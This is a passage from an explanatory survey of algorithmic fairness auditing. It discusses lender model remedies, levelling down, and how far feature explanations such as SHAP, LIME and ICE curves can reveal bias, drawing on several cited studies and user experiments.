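The companies then proposed fairer models. Two of them suggested dropping the features that their tools had identified. For the boosted trees, the better of these proposals reduced the gap but also greatly reduced accuracy, while the other lowered accuracy without reducing the gap. A proposal to reweight the training data changed almost nothing, perhaps because it used only four different weights.

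Three automated methods worked better. The first trained the model to minimize both prediction errors and the gap between groups. The second added adversarial training. The third tried many combinations of features and settings without using race, and a separate team then compared the resulting models for fairness. Before the changes, the boosted-tree models approved about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of White applicants at a cutoff of 20% predicted risk. The fairest model from each method raised the minority approval rate by 10, 11 and 20 percentage points, respectively, and the White rate by 2, 0 and 8 points. The ratio of minority to White approval rates rose from about 0.72 to between 0.83 and 0.88.

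But the false approval rate for minority applicants, which reflects people who receive credit and then default, also rose by 7, 8 and 16 points. A lender that wanted a smaller increase could choose a model between the original and the fairest one. Methods that use race in training also carry a legal risk, because some lenders fear that regulators would consider this disparate treatment.

Dropping features sometimes worked. With logistic regression, some proposals improved both accuracy and fairness, partly because the researchers replaced the dropped features with others. One company's own model also improved considerably on the ratio of approval rates, but not on the gap in average predictions. But in a shorter paper from the project, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) concluded that identifying what drives a disparity may be less useful for reducing it in machine-learning models than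 lenders have traditionally assumed.

The study may understate what a careful analyst could achieve. The credit bureau hid the names of some features, so the companies could not use their knowledge of lending to decide which ones made sense. The models also had not gone through the repeated fairness checks that lenders normally carry out. About 250,000 applicants had no recorded outcome, mainly because lenders had rejected them.

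### Measuring again

A remedy that works on one set of applicants may fail on another. Blattner and colleagues tested the fairer models on a second sample, in which minority applicants made up about 30% instead of 20%. All the models were less accurate and less fair on this sample, but those from the automated searches kept their advantage over the originals. New searches on this sample also gave good results when the companies did not receive the applicants' inferred race.

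The second measurement should include each group's accuracy as well as the gap between groups. One remedy that Tomar tested sets a separate cutoff for each group to equalize error rates. It reduced the largest gap in error rates between combinations of race and sex by 8.7 percentage points, but overall accuracy fell by 13.3 points, and accuracy in the worst-off subgroup also fell. Legal scholars call this *levelling down*, because the groups become more equal only by making the model worse for everyone. The lender does something similar when it removes group membership and refuses more people in group A without approving more in group B.

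The worst-off subgroup can also change. When Tomar's cutoff method narrowed a gap by race or sex but did harm at the level of race-sex combinations, a different subgroup was worst off afterwards 73.4% of the time. Rerunning the unadjusted model produced such a change 58.4% of the time, so most of these changes may be noise. Tomar recommends that audit reports name the worst-off subgroup, give its accuracy next to that of the whole population, and state how often a rerun changes which subgroup is worst off.

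## How reliable explanations are as evidence of unfairness

Many researchers treat feature effects and other explanations as direct evidence about fairness. They call a model unfair if race or sex matters in the explanation, and fair if neither does. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, examined claims about explanations and fairness in 175 articles and sorted them into seven kinds. The broadest was that explanations help achieve fairness in general. Others were that they help people report unfairness, find its sources, or reduce it. Deck and colleagues found many of the claims vague, and some beyond what the methods can do. They also distinguish measurable fairness from perceived fairness, because an explanation can make people more content with a decision without changing it.

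### Errors in both directions

A feature effect that differs between groups can be harmless or even useful. Deck and colleagues give the example of hate speech, whose language varies with the group it attacks. A detector that accounts for this can be more accurate and fairer. Similarly, students who can afford coaching and repeated attempts may get higher admissions test scores for the same ability, so a given score may predict college success differently in different groups. Forcing one pattern on everybody would then favour the one that fits the majority. In the cancer study, a model with a separate weight for Black participants' family history estimated their risk more accurately.

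Finding no difference does not show that a model is fair, either. The health-cost algorithm treated patients with identical files the same and still passed over sicker Black patients. Deck and colleagues add that low importance of a protected attribute is neither sufficient nor necessary for equal decision rates. It is not sufficient because other features can carry the same information, as district does in the lender's data.

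To see why it is not necessary, suppose the lender uses one slope of 0.10 for everyone and refuses borrowers with two or more late payments. With the borrower histories from the earlier example, it refuses 30% of group A and 70% of group B. If it allowed group B one more late payment, it would refuse 30% of group A and 40% of group B. Using group membership would therefore shrink the gap from 40 percentage points to 10.

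*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes another way outcomes and explanations can disagree. A model approves two loan applicants who differ only in their group, but it penalizes debt more for the first and rewards income more for the second. The difference could matter later, because the same increase in debt would reduce the first applicant's chances of approval more.

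### Model behaviour, records and causes

Three statements about the lender's slopes are easy to confuse, and each needs different evidence:

- *The model adds 0.15 to the predicted risk per late payment in group B.* An auditor can confirm this by running the model.
- *Recorded defaults rise by 0.15 per late payment in group B.* This requires the outcomes of enough borrowers, and the checks for chance and scale described earlier.
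- *Preventing a late payment would lower a group B borrower's risk by 0.15.* This requires knowledge of what causes late payments and defaults.

A PD curve can support the causal statement only under strict conditions. If the model has learned the true average outcome $Y$ for every combination of features, its PD curve equals the right side of a formula by the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

$$E[\,Y \mid do(x_j = v)\,] = E_{x_{-j}}\Big[\,E\big[\,Y \mid x_j = v,\; x_{-j}\,\big]\Big]$$

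The left side is the average outcome if someone set the feature to $v$ for everyone in the population. The two sides are equal if the other features satisfy Pearl's *backdoor criterion*. Roughly, they must account for all common causes of the feature and the outcome, and the feature must not cause any of them. If people without savings are more likely to pay late and to default, and the files omit savings, the lender's curve fails this condition.

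A partial dependence (PD) curve can miss a difference between groups when a feature lies on the path from the protected attribute to the outcome. Suppose past discrimination has left women with two years less work experience on average, and each year adds 5 percentage points to the chance of an interview. Women's chances are then 10 points lower on average, but a PD curve for gender is flat because it keeps everyone's experience fixed. *Model-Agnostic Auditing* (Hansen and Loftus, 2023) discusses how this and other problems affect audits in which the auditor can only submit inputs and record predictions.

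Another problem is the choice of people in the audit. Hansen and Loftus simulated 2,000 job seekers, with 63% of one gender but only 23% of the other applying for a job. A model trained only on applicants therefore learned from an unrepresentative part of the population. Experience also grew with age at different rates for the two genders. The chance of an interview rose with age for one gender and fell for the other, so average curves mixed two opposite age effects.

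The sample alone can change an average feature effect. Suppose the chance of an interview rises by 2 percentage points per year of age for the gender that applies more often and falls by 2 points for the other. If both genders are equally common among job seekers, the average age effect across all job seekers is zero. Among applicants, it is +0.9 points per year, because 73% of them belong to the gender that applies more often. Separate curves for each gender would show the opposite slopes.

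Explanations would not reveal discrimination against people who had given up applying. Suppose 20 of 100 older women have a contact inside the company and apply, with a 50% chance of an interview. The other 80 would have a 10% chance and do not apply. Men of the same age have a 50% chance. The applicants' records would show women and men getting interviews at the same rate, although only 18% of the women would get one if all 100 applied.

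Popoola and Sheppard argue more generally that, without causal assumptions, observed data cannot establish that explanations are fair. They define explanations as fair if people with the same task-relevant features receive the same distribution of explanations in every group. Somebody still has to decide which features are relevant to the task, which is difficult. A model that treats the lender's two districts differently may satisfy the definition if district counts as relevant, but may fail it otherwise.

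Some scholars doubt that it always makes sense to ask what would have happened if a person's sex were different. Deck and colleagues cite Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann, who argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex means socially. If so, it is unclear who "the same person with a different sex" would be. An auditor can still change the entry for sex in a file and see whether the prediction changes, but this tests how the model uses that entry, not how sex affects a person's life.

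### What a SHAP value can reveal

With some explanation methods, it can be hard to tell even what the model does. The table shows three possible models of default risk that use only the number of late payments. The borrowers are spread evenly over the four values of that number.

| Late payments | Rising | Stepped | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
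| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average prediction | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| SHAP value at two late payments | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Effect of a third late payment | +0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |

A borrower with two late payments gets the same SHAP value for late payments from all three models, but a third late payment would raise the predicted risk in one model, leave it unchanged in another and lower it in the third. A SHAP value of zero doesn't show how another late payment would change the prediction either. If the average borrower has one late payment, a group B borrower with one late payment gets a SHAP value of zero under the lender's original model, even though a second late payment would add 0.15 to the predicted risk.

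Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem affects every method with two properties: the credits add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, and in a model without interactions each feature gets the credit it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path between two cases.

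Suppose an auditor uses the credits for one person to decide whether the model responds to a feature near that person's value. Let *sensitivity* be the guaranteed chance of a correct answer when it does respond, and *specificity* the guaranteed chance when it does not. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks,

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Guessing gives the same total. An auditor who answers "yes" at random 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.70, which add up to 1.

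The theorem concerns guarantees that must hold for every model in the class, so SHAP can still give correct answers for some models, as it does for straight-line ones. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average across models, including in tests on eight standard data sets. They cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded from Shapley values near zero that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival, which does not follow.

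Their alternative is to run the model many times with different values of the feature. An ICE curve does this, so the theorem does not apply to it. SHAP values from many borrowers with different histories also contain more information than one borrower's value. In the table above, SHAP values for all four histories would be enough to tell the three models apart.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, asked when an explanation of a single prediction adds anything to the prediction itself. Many models could have produced a given prediction, and an explanation rules some of them out. Write $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$ for the models that agree with the prediction and $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$ for those that also agree with the explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if

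$$\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}) < \mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal F_{\text{predict}})$$

where Rad is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a set of models can fit random labels. SHAP values are not informative in this sense if the model may be any decision tree, but they are if the tree is shallow. Slopes at a single point are informative only if the model's slopes and curvature are limited.

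Günther and colleagues therefore doubt that current explanations of single predictions can satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. They suggest that developers also disclose how simple or stable the model is, or guarantee that an explanation holds across a neighbourhood of similar cases. Regional effects partly provide this guarantee if the individual curves within the region are close together.

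### Explanations that fit some groups worse

Some methods explain a complicated model by fitting a simple one to its predictions. LIME, for example, fits a straight-line model around one case. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured the *fidelity* of these simple models, meaning how well they match the original model, in each group. They used data on incomes, law students' bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending.

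With LIME, fidelity for the worst-served group was 0.1 to 21.4 percentage points below the average. The largest shortfall was for a racial group in the bar-exam data, when LIME explained a neural network. For substitute models that covered the whole data set at once, the shortfall reached 13.5 points. The group with the worst explanations was not always a minority. A more robust training method for LIME reduced the gaps for neural networks on three of the four data sets but did not remove them.

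SHAP had no gap between groups when it used all the features, because its credits add up to the prediction for every person by construction. This does not make the credits equally useful for every group. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited SHAP to fewer features, as people often do to keep explanations short.

Balagopalan and colleagues also proved when a substitute preserves the original model's group gap. If $\hat f$ is the substitute and $f$ the original, then

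$$\mathrm{gap}(\hat f) - \mathrm{gap}(f) = \overline{(\hat f - f)}_B - \overline{(\hat f - f)}_A$$

where the gap is group B's average prediction minus group A's, and the bars denote averages within each group. Suppose a model refuses 30% of group A and 50% of group B, while the substitute refuses 35% and 45%. If the substitute is wrong about only 5% of each group, its fidelity is 95% in both. But it halves the group gap, from 20 points to 10, because its errors run in opposite directions.

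Conversely, for a neural network trained on the income data, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women, but the average errors differed by only 0.8 points. The explanations were much less faithful for one sex but still gave nearly the right gap between the groups. An auditor who relies on a substitute model should therefore check both the difference in fidelity and the difference in average errors.

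### Finding biased predictions in hate-speech detection

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested explanations on language models that classify online comments as toxic or not. They compared 16 variants of methods that give each word a share of the credit for a prediction. For each comment, they recorded the largest credit given to a word that names a race, gender or religion. They then replaced the named group with another and measured how far the predicted probability moved:

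$$\mathrm{IU}(x) = \Big|\, f(x) - \text{average of } f \text{ over the versions naming other groups} \,\Big|$$

The better methods gave more credit to the identity words in comments with a large IU, the researchers' measure of individual unfairness. In one test, the researchers ranked 4,000 predictions about race-related comments by how much credit the identity words received. Replacing the group changed the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the top half and 0.09 points in the bottom half. Having language models judge the same predictions worked much less well. The smaller of the two judges, Qwen3-4B, classified only 86 as biased, and these had a lower average IU than the rest. Wang and colleagues also report that explanations helped people in a small audit study.

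When the goal was to choose the fairest of several models, however, none of the explanation methods ranked them as reliably as measuring IU directly on a few hundred comments. The explanations also often took more computing time. Neither the explanations nor direct measurement predicted better than chance how the models would rank on new comments by differences in error rates between groups.

The success with individual predictions is not very surprising, because a method that measures how strongly a prediction depends on the word "Muslim" should be good at finding predictions that change when somebody replaces that word. The experiment does not show that explanations can reveal other kinds of unfairness, such as human labellers misjudging comments.

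Wang and colleagues also used explanations to train fairer models by adding a penalty for relying on identity words. The penalty consistently reduced differences between groups in the share of toxic comments the model missed, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. An explanation method can thus help improve a model even if it is a poor guide to which of several finished models is fairest.

### Whether people notice an unfair model

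A correct explanation can still fail to alert its reader to unfairness. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed explanations of a loan model to 818 people, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning. The original model approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set. In the first part of the study, 438 participants each saw one of six kinds of explanation for the same seven loan scenarios. The table gives their average scores.

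| Explanation | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP values as stacked bars | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP values along a single bar | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| Table of feature contributions (ELI5) | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| One person's ICE curves | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| If-then rules (Anchors) | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People who saw ICE curves noticed the least bias and trusted the model most. This matters for audits of feature effects, which often rely on such curves. However, only one of the seven scenarios showed a man and a woman with otherwise identical features side by side, while the rest showed a single applicant. Some of the comprehension questions were also about feature importance, which ICE curves do not show directly.

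When Kaufman and colleagues let people see exact values by moving the mouse over the curves, comprehension rose by 0.68 standard deviations and perceived bias by 0.22, while trust fell by 0.26. In another experiment, people who saw a fairer version of the model, with similar approval rates across sexes and age groups, perceived less bias than people who saw the biased model, by 0.33 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random person who saw the biased model would report more bias than a random person who saw the fairer one only about 59% of the time. Some participants considered even the fairer model discriminatory because its features included sex and age.

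*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) describes an experiment with a much cruder model, which predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and everybody else would pass. Its accuracy was 93.7%, slightly below the 94.8% from predicting that everybody would pass. The 83 participants each reviewed eight candidates. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and basic information about the model's origin. The others also saw accuracy statistics, and some of them saw further details about the candidate and similar people. All the information was correct, but none of it revealed the model's rule.

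In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the other two groups. People who saw the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the rest. Nobody described the rule fully. The groups differed significantly in how fair they considered the model on race, but not on gender or bias in general. Comparing predictions by race and sex would have exposed the rule at once, so the experiment does not show that people would miss it if they saw the right explanation.

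Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested a display closer to such a comparison. They gave 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard that showed fairness scores for each demographic group, instead of feature explanations, for an algorithm that suggests vacancies. Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly named the most disadvantaged group for an attribute of their choice. Only four named a wrong group, and most other failures were vague answers, such as "gender" instead of "women".

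The participants often found the disadvantaged group without understanding the scores. Their median result on a test of understanding was 43%, and individual results did not predict who found the group. People who spent more time on the task did better. Participants who already knew fairness measures felt more confident, but their test results were hardly better. An auditor's confidence in reading a fairness display is therefore weak evidence that the reading is right.

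Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested whether a warning about bias changes what people decide. Forty-eight people without expertise made parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with both AI recommendations and a graphic about the AI's possible ethnic bias. The researchers constructed the cases so that criminal history was unrelated to race or sex. Participants showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias with the graphic than when they decided alone, but the improvement over recommendations without the graphic was marginal.

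The recommendations were deliberately balanced, so they may account for much of the benefit. A random number generator produced the bias figures in the graphic. The experiment shows that information about bias can influence decisions, but not that people can recognize a biased model from its explanations.

### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of explanations can reply that a lead can be good without being proof. Deck and colleagues themselves recommend treating explanations as one of many tools. Suppose a model has 100 features, ten of which have an unjustified difference in effect between groups. An auditor's search flags eight of these ten and 27 of the other 90. Only 8 of the 35 flagged features, or 23%, have a problem, so a flag alone would be a poor basis for an accusation. But the auditor can find 80% of the problems by investigating about a third of the features.

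The credit study by FinRegLab and Stanford gives this reply some support, because the better tools usually found features that contributed to the approval gap. Wang and colleagues' ranking of comments by the attribution given to identity words also gives it some support.

The reply is weaker for features the search does not flag. In the example, only 2 of the 65 unflagged features have an unjustified difference in effect, but this count does not include faults that leave the effects equal, such as the health-cost algorithm's label. A model's owner can also shape explanations to conceal unfairness. An auditor therefore also needs checks that do not start from an explanation, such as comparing predictions with independently measured outcomes in each group.
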